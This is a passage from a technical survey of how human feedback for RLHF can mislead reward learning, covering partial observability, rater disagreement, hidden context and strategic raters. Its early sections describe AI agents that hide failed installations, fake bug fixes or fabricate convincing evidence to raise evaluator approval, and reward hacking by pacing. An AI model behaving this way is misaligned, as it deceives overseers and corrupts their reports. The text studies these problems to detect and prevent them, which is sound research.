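Each feature ω has a value R(ω). The true return is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The evaluator instead weights each value by how strongly they believe the feature is present. The feedback determines the return function if the evaluator's beliefs, across everything they see, span all the combinations of features that can occur. If nothing an evaluator sees ever makes them suspect that a backup was deleted, their ratings contain no information about how bad deleting one would be.

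Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can be used instead if a linear map can translate its features into the evaluator's in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

### Why a single output is not enough

Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows both the complete policy and how the environment works. For this evaluator, J_obs equals J, even though the evaluator still sees only the log.

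In the CUDA example, suppose the evaluator knows that the agent always attempts the installation and hides failures. A silent log then means a hidden failure, with a return of −5, and a success message means a return of 11. At a 50% chance of success the average is 3, which is the policy's true return. If the evaluator knows instead that the agent always stops after the drivers, the correct value for the same silent log is 1. An evaluator who sees one silent log from an unknown policy has to use one value for both cases. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely, that value is −2, which is too high for the first policy and too low for the second.

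An evaluator's beliefs can be accurate before training and still create the wrong incentive. If, before training, 10% of silent logs come from hidden failures, an evaluator with p_H = 10% is calibrated. But this is far below the threshold of 5/6, so training favours hiding failures, and the belief becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

No real evaluator knows an agent's whole policy, but an evaluator can learn part of it from a batch of logs from the same version. Suppose half of all CUDA installations fail, and a batch contains ten success messages, ten silent logs and no error messages. An agent that reported its failures would get ten successes and no failures only about once in 1,000 batches. Each log looks fine on its own, but together they are strong evidence that the agent is hiding failures.

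Without such knowledge, evaluators may be unable to prevent the problem however they answer. Lang and colleagues prove this with a small example, adapted here to code. An assistant can leave a bug in place, fake a fix or attempt a real one. A fake fix is worth no more than the bug, but in the logs it looks the same as a real fix. A real attempt usually works but sometimes visibly fails. If evaluators favour logs that look fixed, faking rates highest because it looks fixed every time. If they favour logs that look unfixed, leaving the bug in place rates highest, so no way of rating the logs makes a real attempt the best choice.

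### Convincing answers and missing text

Evaluators who can look at everything may still lack the time or skill to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens then. One small language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People judged the answers within three minutes and the programs within ten, before and after RLHF. Human approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness hardly changed:

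| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. The trained models fabricated more believable evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs by hand may be fooled in the same way.

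This became a standard example of RLHF teaching models to mislead people, but later work has weakened the evidence for it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two serious problems in the story experiments. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained received fewer than 500 tokens (word pieces) of each story, although the average story has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened stories.

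Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment that used the general reward model, with a newer language model, the full stories and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the other changes may also have helped to remove that pattern.

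In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that many developers cut long inputs. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice. They do not dispute the general risk, which they say has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

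The human judgements still show that people approved more wrong answers after this training, since the evaluators did have the stories. But the study no longer supports the claim that a well-built RLHF process would have the same effect. The programming result is less clear. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off and the length limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment or repeat any of the human tests.

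The dispute also shows that a reward model can have less information than the people whose judgments it imitates. Even perfect human labels would not have helped, because the reward model had no way to connect them to the story.

### What people judge in a short segment

Evaluators of long tasks often compare short segments of trajectories instead of whole ones. The usual assumption is that they prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure it by regret, which is how much a segment reduces the return that was still possible at its start. Let V\*(s) be the best expected return from state s onward. If actions have predictable effects and there is no discounting, then

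regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of evaluators prefer the first.

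In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a wall and another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher partial return because it hasn't crashed yet. Regret doesn't depend on how chance events turn out, so buying a lottery ticket still counts as a bad decision in a segment where the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people recruited online for a delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted these preferences better than partial return did, and training with it produced policies that fitted people's interests better. They also prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret is enough to determine which policies are optimal, while preferences based on partial return may not be. For example, adding 2 points to every step doesn't change which of two equally long segments has the higher partial return, but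 it turns the penalty of −1 per step into a bonus of +1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever.

The regret model also makes a strong assumption, that people recognize the best decision when they see it. The two models agree when actions have predictable effects and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main RLHF method for language models can be derived from either model.

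*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the case where people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by partial return. The fitted reward for a step is then the negative of its regret, or r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s). This is the original reward plus a potential-based bonus with V\* as the potential, so an exact fit leaves the best policy unchanged. However, a constant error per step again goes undetected. In the example, a step forward has a fitted reward of 0 and a step back has −2. If every fitted reward is more than 1 point too high, a step forward and a step back have a positive total, so an agent can keep gaining reward by pacing back and forth.

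Even the regret model leaves out the agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a choice between two paths where preferring the better one can lead to a worse policy, because the trained agent may not be able to follow that path safely. Suppose a quick way of updating a database is worth 10 if it works and −100 if the assistant makes a mistake, while a slow way is reliably worth 5. The quick way is better only if the assistant makes a mistake less than about 4.5% of the time. An evaluator who imagines an assistant that never makes mistakes will recommend the quick way even to one that makes them 10% of the time, for which its average return is −1.

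According to this theory, evaluators should judge segments by what the best policy that training can produce would achieve, not by perfect play. In the human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities had a statistically significant effect on their preferences. Two groups can therefore label the same segments differently if they have heard different things about the agent.

### Comparing ratings with and without the full record

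Developers can start by listing events that differ in ways that matter but look the same to the evaluator. For a coding assistant, these might include a test that passed and a test that never ran, or a file that the assistant read and one whose contents it guessed. The simplest fix is to make the two look different. In the CUDA example, a part of the log that the agent cannot change could record which installations it attempted and whether each one succeeded. The evaluator could then distinguish an agent that stopped from one that hid a failed installation. This would remove the reason to hide errors or attempt a hopeless installation, and nobody would need to model the evaluator's beliefs.

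Where this is impossible, developers can have the same episodes rated twice, first from the usual view and then from the full record. The first rating minus the second estimates G_obs − G for each episode. Averaging the positive and negative differences separately gives E⁺ and E⁻, which could cancel out in a single average. These figures are most useful for comparing versions. If a new version has a higher E⁺ than the old one and gets better ratings from the usual view, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the old version. If its E⁻ and its ratings from the full record have both fallen, it meets the definition of overjustification.

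Ratings from the full record are expensive, but finding common problems requires only a modest number of them. If 5% of episodes contain a hidden failure, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. These ratings are only as good as the evaluator's ability to use the record, so rating a long program may require running more tests as well as reading the code.

The reward model's input needs a separate check. Developers can give a competent person exactly the text that the reward model receives, with no time limit, and ask which output is better. If the person can't tell because the text leaves out necessary information, the reward model can't learn to tell either, however good the labels are.

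For short segments, developers can include test pairs with equal rewards but clearly different decisions, such as one step towards the goal and one step away from it. An even split suggests that raters are adding up rewards, while a strong preference suggests that they are judging decisions. Telling all raters the same facts about what the agent can do removes another source of disagreement.

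## Checking whether raters agree with themselves and with each other

Raters who see the same record and know the same facts can still disagree. Suppose 60% of the answers to a comparison favour response A and 40% favour response B. This split could come from an unsure group, in which every rater has a 60% chance of picking A each time, or from a divided group, in which 60% of the raters always pick A and the rest always pick B.

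One answer per rater cannot distinguish the two groups, however many raters there are, but a second answer from each rater can. An unsure rater picks A twice with probability 0.6 · 0.6 = 36% and B twice with probability 0.4 · 0.4 = 16%, so the two answers agree 52% of the time. In the divided group, each rater's two answers always agree. Second answers from eight raters are enough to distinguish these extremes, because eight unsure raters would all repeat their first answers only about once in 190 trials.

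A reward model fitted to the pooled answers scores A higher than the other response by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for both groups, so the policy learns to prefer A. That suits the unsure group, whose members all lean slightly towards A, but 40% of the divided group get the response they always reject.

### What repeated answers identify

Some raters may have no preference and pick a response only because the form requires one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, include this possibility and work out which kinds of feedback can separate the explanations. All four groups below produce a 60/40 split:

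| Group | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with themselves | "No preference", if the form allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% always prefer A, 80% never have a preference and guess | 52% | 60% | 80% |
| Everyone prefers A 20% of the time and otherwise guesses | 52% | 52% | 80% |

Let m be the probability that a given rater picks A minus the probability that they pick B. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by τ, the variance of m across raters, and prove that

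P(two raters disagree) − P(one rater disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

In the divided group this difference is 48% − 0%, so τ = 0.96. In the unsure group both probabilities are 48%, so τ = 0. From single anonymous answers, developers can estimate only the average of m. Repeats also let them estimate τ, and a "no preference" option lets them estimate how often raters have no preference. Developers need both repeats and the option, because the first and last groups in the table give the same results on repeats.

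The formula also holds for averages over many comparisons. With 400 repeats spread over a data set, the standard error of average self-agreement is at most 2.5 percentage points. Measuring τ that precisely for a single comparison would take hundreds of repeats of that comparison.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data. They also assume that a rater's second answer does not depend on the first, which may be false if raters remember their first answer. For example, if unsure raters remember and repeat it half the time, self-agreement rises from 52% to 76%, and the formula gives τ = 0.48 even though there is no lasting disagreement.

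Even an accurate τ does not explain why raters disagree. They may hold different values or have read the instructions differently. Repeated ratings also cannot reveal an error that all raters share.

### When majorities go in a circle

Sometimes no set of rewards can fit the raters' choices. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
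- C, then A, then B

Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. For a two-thirds majority, the Bradley-Terry model needs a reward difference of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The three differences would therefore have to add up to 2.08, but for any rewards

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Each rater here is consistent, and the cycle appears only when developers pool the answers. A single rater can also produce a cycle, and one who guesses on all three comparisons does so a quarter of the time. If the same raters compared all three pairs, developers can check each rater's answers to see which explanation applies. They cannot detect cycles in data with only two responses per prompt.

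*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the usual fitting procedure ranks the responses in such data by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. In the cycle, every response wins half of its comparisons on average, so all three get the same reward. The model then predicts an even split for each of the three comparisons, although each actually splits two to one.

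Borda count can also overrule a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, and the fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A. If C were not in the data, A would get the highest reward. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses were in the comparisons, which can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

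### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input. It might be who the rater is, which instructions they followed or what day it was.

In their main example, a company trains a chatbot for college admissions on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and do not want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to each of the 80% of users with high incomes and 10 points to each of the other 20%. Showing it has an average value of 0.8 · (−1) + 0.2 · 10 = +1.2, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the information were worth only 1 point to low-income users, its average value would be −0.6 but the comparisons would be the same, so no algorithm could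 tell from them whether showing it does more good than harm.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general for comparisons with hidden context. One can still recover the ranking by average value in some cases, such as when the context adds independent variation of the same kind to every response.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are different types of user, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward without data about the raters. If developers know which type of user gave each answer, they can estimate how strongly each type feels from how consistently its members choose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, low-income users would choose the information 73% of the time if it were worth 1 point to them, and almost always if it were worth 10. This estimate is reliable only if consistency reflects how much is at stake.

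Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a real case of hidden context, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set. In half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward model does not see which instruction applied. The test used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one:

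| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses a reward model that learns a range of possible scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of that range penalizes those on which the two instructions conflict. The same model can help detect hidden context. The responses explained 63% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone, 53% for harmlessness alone and 41% for the mixture.

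These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison, since a different version of the method gave 0.53 for the mixture. A wide range of scores can also come from either conflicting instructions or guessing, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors as hidden context too. If developers record which instruction applied to each comparison, they can train a separate reward model for each instruction.

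### Rankings of three responses

Pairwise comparisons can also hide which groups of raters exist. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis showed in 2025 that binary comparisons are not enough to identify such groups in their setting, whereas richer feedback such as rankings can be, as Saravanan and colleagues report. A small example shows how three-way rankings help:

| | Half of the raters | Other half | Each pairwise comparison |
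|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | 50/50 |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50/50 |

The two populations produce the same data if each rater compares only one pair. If each rater ranks all three responses, the data differ, because everyone in the first population puts B in the middle and everyone in the second puts A there. Developers who want a response that nobody ranks last would choose B for the first population and A for the second.

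*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise treats such differences between groups as a reason to collect richer feedback, such as three-way comparisons. In this example, developers could also reconstruct the rankings from pairwise answers if each rater compared all three pairs and the records showed which answers came from the same rater.

### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

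Raters may also lack an opinion without knowing it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of raters' answers reflect no settled opinion. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

They place answers on a spectrum by how much they reveal about a person's values. Their examples come from PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which one rater gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale:

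| Kind of answer | Example of one rater's scores | Share of the 44 cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
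| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 9% | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | 2% | Use it for training |

The shares describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also required judgement about which preferences are plausible. For example, a rater who scored the greeting differently might have tired of it.

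Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether raters give similar answers when they see the same item at a different time, in different words or in a different order, and when several items concern the same value. These four checks don't detect a rater who consistently understands "helpful" as "informative" while others understand it as "emotionally supportive". To find such differences, developers need to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to particular items.

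The second data set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that they judged to have the same meaning:

| Prompts with the same meaning | Raters whose scores differ by more than 30 points | Difference between average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 14.9 |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 22.2% | 1.1 |
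| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 0.0 |

Individual raters were about equally unstable on the reactor and app prompts. The differences almost cancelled out on the app prompts, as noise does, but one wording of the reactor prompts raised the average by 14.9 points, and adding more raters would not remove that difference. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

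### Does removing inconsistent raters bias the sample?

An obvious response is to drop raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They also find that average ratings from the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters differ by over 13 points out of 100. They report this gap as the effect of dropping the less consistent raters, but since the halves are about equal in size, dropping one would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

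To get the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Any split would probably change some verdicts, so a randomly chosen half would be a useful comparison.

Removing inconsistent raters can bias the sample because the less consistent raters were also more lenient. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Suppose 60 raters consider a prompt acceptable and 40 consider it harmful. If a filter removes half of the first group and a tenth of the second, 30 acceptable verdicts and 36 harmful ones remain, so the majority verdict changes from acceptable to harmful.

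The measure of inconsistency may itself favour strict raters. It divides the variance of a rater's scores within a topic, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for random groups of prompts that the same person rated. It does not use repeated items. For example, five prompts on one topic might range from a request for safety advice to a request for dangerous instructions. A rater who scores all five 90 counts as consistent, while one who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may count as inconsistent despite making finer distinctions. The first rater's average is 90 and the second's is 50, so part of the link between consistency and strictness could come from the measure.

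Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid answers, and they leave open whether it improves reward models. They also analyzed the variation in inconsistency that rater characteristics such as age and education did not explain. About half of it was between topics and only 11% was between raters, which is a reason to examine topics before raters.

Developers can also keep every rater but give some less weight. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by each rater's reliability β. A rater with β = 0 guesses, and the higher β is, the more closely a rater's choices follow the shared reward. This model can misclassify a minority as poor raters. If the same 40% of raters oppose the majority throughout the data, the best-fitting β for them is negative, so the model counts their votes for one response as evidence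 for the other, even though they may give the same answer every time they see the same item. Self-agreement on repeated items is therefore a better test of reliability than agreement with the majority, although it cannot show whether the rater is right.

Before dropping raters, developers can compare those raters' first answers with the other raters' first answers on the same items. If the two groups consistently differ in one direction, dropping those raters would reduce noise but also change whose views the data represent.

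### Changes in a rater's state

A rater's judgement may also change systematically during the work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained stress come to prefer responses that immediately validate the user's feelings. The paper presents a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from raters. The evidence it cites for stressful conditions comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material.

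Its model shows why a small effect could matter. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in a changed state, and that state raises their probability of choosing the validating response by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With illustrative values of f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53/47, and the fitted reward difference rises from 0 to 0.12. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the validating response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 0.1, also an illustrative value, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

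The planned pilot would compare the emotional style of three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from successive stages of training. It could show whether the proposed text measures work, but not whether stressed raters caused any difference between the versions. Testing that would require rater histories or a controlled experiment.

Repeating items within a session directly tests whether raters' preferences shift. Suppose raters compare 200 pairs, each with a validating response and a more practical one, early in a session and again near the end, and 40 answers change. If 20 changes go each way, they look like noise. If 30 go towards the validating response and 10 away from it, the raters' preferences have probably shifted, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. Either fatigue or practice could cause the shift, but the effects of fatigue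 should fade after a break, while those of practice should last.

### Comparing raters with a committee of models

Before these studies, researchers often looked for unreliable labels by comparing them with models' judgements. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) scored Anthropic's comparisons with eight of the best reward models of the time. None of the models agreed with the human label on 7.1% of the comparisons, and only one to three agreed on another 18.7%.

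Three people then re-examined samples of the data, with the options "both are good" and "both are bad". When all eight models had rejected a label and the three people agreed with the models, the cause was a clear labelling mistake in 64% of cases. For many comparisons about harmlessness, they found both responses bad, which raters could not indicate on the original form.

A committee can find careless mistakes, but its members can share a bias, as can the panels of AI judges described earlier. Yeh and colleagues chose the models by their scores on a benchmark of human preferences, so the committee may also share the raters' bias. Cleaning the data by committee vote would then strengthen that bias. Yeh and colleagues did get better results by training a model on data cleaned with the committee's help, but GPT-4 judged those results and may have had similar preferences.

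*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that testing a reward model on fresh labels from the same raters has the same weakness. If stress affected both the training labels and the fresh ones, the reward model will look accurate because it has learned the effect.

### Records to keep

Most of these checks are cheap if developers plan them before collecting labels and impossible afterwards. Public preference data sets often lack reliable rater identifiers and rarely contain repeated items. The essential records are:

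| Record | What developers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Rater, under a pseudonym | Whether disagreement lies within raters or between them, and whether lasting groups exist |
| Order of the items and position of the responses | Whether answers change during a session or depend on which response comes first |
| Time of each answer, including breaks | Whether raters rush, and whether a change follows long work or new instructions |
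| Repeated items, linked to the first answer | How often raters agree with themselves, and whether their changes favour one side |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater. The repeats should appear in a different session if possible, and otherwise with at least 20 items in between. At a rate of 5%, a rater must judge at least 300 items to reach 15 repeats, so projects with many occasional raters need a higher rate or can only estimate average self-agreement across raters. With 20 repeats, a measured self-agreement of 75% has a standard error of about 10 points, which is precise enough to distinguish the rater from someone who guesses but not from someone whose true rate is 85%.

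Half of the repeated comparisons should swap the positions of the two responses. A rater who always picks the response on the left will agree with themselves whenever the positions stay the same, but will choose the other response whenever they are swapped.

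## Checking whether raters gain by misreporting

A rater who answers repeated items consistently may still be misreporting. Feedback is strategic when raters choose an answer for its effect on the model or on their pay, not because they believe it. The resulting error is systematic because it always favors whatever benefits the rater.

In the college admissions chatbot example from the previous section, a small amount of misreporting can change what the chatbot shows. If developers estimate how strongly each group feels from how consistently it answers, the chatbot will show the Pell Grant information, which has an average value of +1.2 points. High-income users, for whom the information is worth −1, choose the response without it 73% of the time when they answer honestly. If they raise that rate above 92%, the information appears to be worth less than −2.5 points to them, the average turns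 negative and the chatbot leaves it out. Every answer they change favors the response they do prefer, but with such a weak preference they would honestly have chosen the other one more often.

Ordinary RLHF pools the answers without estimating how strongly each group feels, but raters can gain by misreporting there too. In the earlier Borda count example, B received the highest reward although 60% of raters ranked the responses A, B, C. If just over a third of these raters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls below A's, and A, their favourite, receives the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore treats annotators as strategic once they understand how their answers are combined.

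A rater who prefers B but reports preferring C gives the same answer as a rater who does prefer C, and the log contains only the answer.

### A false report that pays

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who want the final policy to suit them. Each response has known features φ, and each rater has weights θ that determine what the response is worth to them:

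r(response) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Honest raters make Bradley-Terry choices based on their true weights, while strategic raters base theirs on invented weights. A method is strategyproof if no rater can raise their own expected return by using invented weights, whatever the others report.

One method that fails this test is MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the policy under which the worst-off rater does best. In the example, the policy can give response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or response b, with features (3/4, 0). The first feature might be brevity and the second detail. The raters have made enough comparisons that their reported weights are known exactly.

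| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, true weights (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| **Lower value if both are honest** | **1/2** | **3/8** |
| Rater 1, false weights (1/2, −1/2) | 0 | 3/8 |
| **Lower value after the false report** | **0** | **3/8** |

If both raters are honest, the method picks a, and rater 1 gets 1/2. With the false weights, a appears worth 1/2 · 1/2 − 1/2 · 1/2 = 0 to rater 1, and b appears worth 1/2 · 3/4 − 1/2 · 0 = 3/8. The method now picks b, which is really worth 3/4 to rater 1.

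The result is the same if the policy can choose at random. If it gives b with probability p, the reported values are 3p/8 for rater 1 and 1/2 − p/8 for rater 2. The lower of these is 3p/8, which is highest at p = 1, so the policy always gives b. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the false weights (1, −1), which also yield 3/4 for rater 1 when the policy has to pick a single response. But if it can mix, it gives b with probability 4/7, where the two reported values are equal, and rater 1 gets only 9/14, or about 0.64. This more extreme misreport makes b look so good for rater 1 that the method sometimes gives a to raise rater 2's reported value.

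The lie lowers the return of the worst-off rater, whom the method is meant to protect, from 1/2 to 3/8. The lie is also hard to see in the data. When two responses differ only by one unit of detail, rater 1 would honestly choose each half the time. With the false weights, rater 1 chooses the more detailed one 38% of the time, as would an honest rater who mildly dislikes detail.

Maximizing the average return instead of the minimum does not prevent manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater claims to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. With suitable numbers, this false claim reduces the raters' total return from almost 1 to 0.01, and that rater gains 0.01.

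### The cost of preventing manipulation

A method can be strategyproof, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method performs poorly in the worst case. With k raters, it achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible average return in some situations, and collecting more comparisons does not raise this limit.

The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under that theorem, a strategyproof rule that does not use chance must either follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two of the options. Either kind of rule can pick a poor response. Suppose a rule follows the first of ten raters, who values response a at 1 and response b at almost 1, while the other nine value b at 1 and a at almost nothing. The rule picks a, which has an average value of about 0.1, although b's average is almost 1. A rule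 limited to two options fails when both are worthless to everyone and a third is good.

Following a randomly chosen rater has the same worst case. If each of the ten raters has a different favourite but all share a second choice they like nearly as much, the rule never picks that second choice, because it always picks one rater's favourite.

To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and propose an algorithm with three steps:

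1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a region of uncertainty around the estimate.
2. Take the median weight across raters for each feature, for every combination of weights inside the regions.
3. Choose the policy whose average return is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The main assumption is that a policy can set each feature independently. The best policy then turns each feature up or down as far as possible, depending only on the sign of its median weight. A rater who likes detail can push the median towards detail by reporting honestly and gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median does not depend on how far the values on either side are from it. The assumption fails in the example above, where more brevity means less detail.

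Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the possible gain is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

constant · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ is small if the rater's comparisons cover everything that a policy might do. Four times as many comparisons halve this bound. If raters are honest, the policy falls short of the best average return by at most

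constant · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + constant · k · κ\* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ\* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks with more raters, but the second grows unless each rater also makes many more comparisons. The algorithm therefore suits a stable panel better than a crowd of occasional users.

The first term also depends on the median weight being close to the average, which it isn't when preferences are lopsided. In the admissions example, the median weight on the Pell Grant information is −1 and the average is +1.2, and recruiting more raters would not reduce that difference.

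*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) arrives at a similar trade-off in a different way. It assumes linear rewards and a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses. Deciding each choice by a vote is strategyproof, because raters can report only which response they prefer. Following a random rater is also strategyproof. Even pooled RLHF is strategyproof if raters always choose the response they prefer and the deployed model faces the same pairs as the raters did. This result doesn't cover the Borda example, because the policy there searches for the best of three responses.

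Voting removes the reward for exaggeration by ignoring how much people care. The worst case is when a small group strongly prefers something that the majority weakly opposes. The loss from following a random rater then has no upper limit relative to the best result. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. Developers therefore have to decide whether they worry more about exaggeration or about overriding a minority with a lot at stake.

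### Paying raters by comparing their answers

Many paid raters do not care how the model behaves, but they can earn more per hour by answering without reading. Peer prediction is meant to reward careful answers when no correct answers are available, by comparing raters' answers with each other. Paying for agreement alone would fail, because raters who always say "good" agree all the time.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyse a score that corrects for this:

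score = P(agreement on the same task) − P(agreement on different tasks)

To compute the score, the developers pick one task that both raters judged, plus a separate task for each rater. Raters earn a point if they agree on the shared task and lose a point if their answers on the two separate tasks match. The raters must not know which tasks serve which purpose.

In a numerical example from Shnayder and colleagues, two careful raters both find the response good on 40% of tasks and both find it bad on 30%. They disagree on the rest, so each says "good" 55% of the time. Two honest answers on different tasks then match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The last row adds two raters who say "good" whenever a response is long, which half of the responses are:

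| Raters' behaviour | Agreement, same task | Agreement, different tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "good" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Both judge by length alone | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

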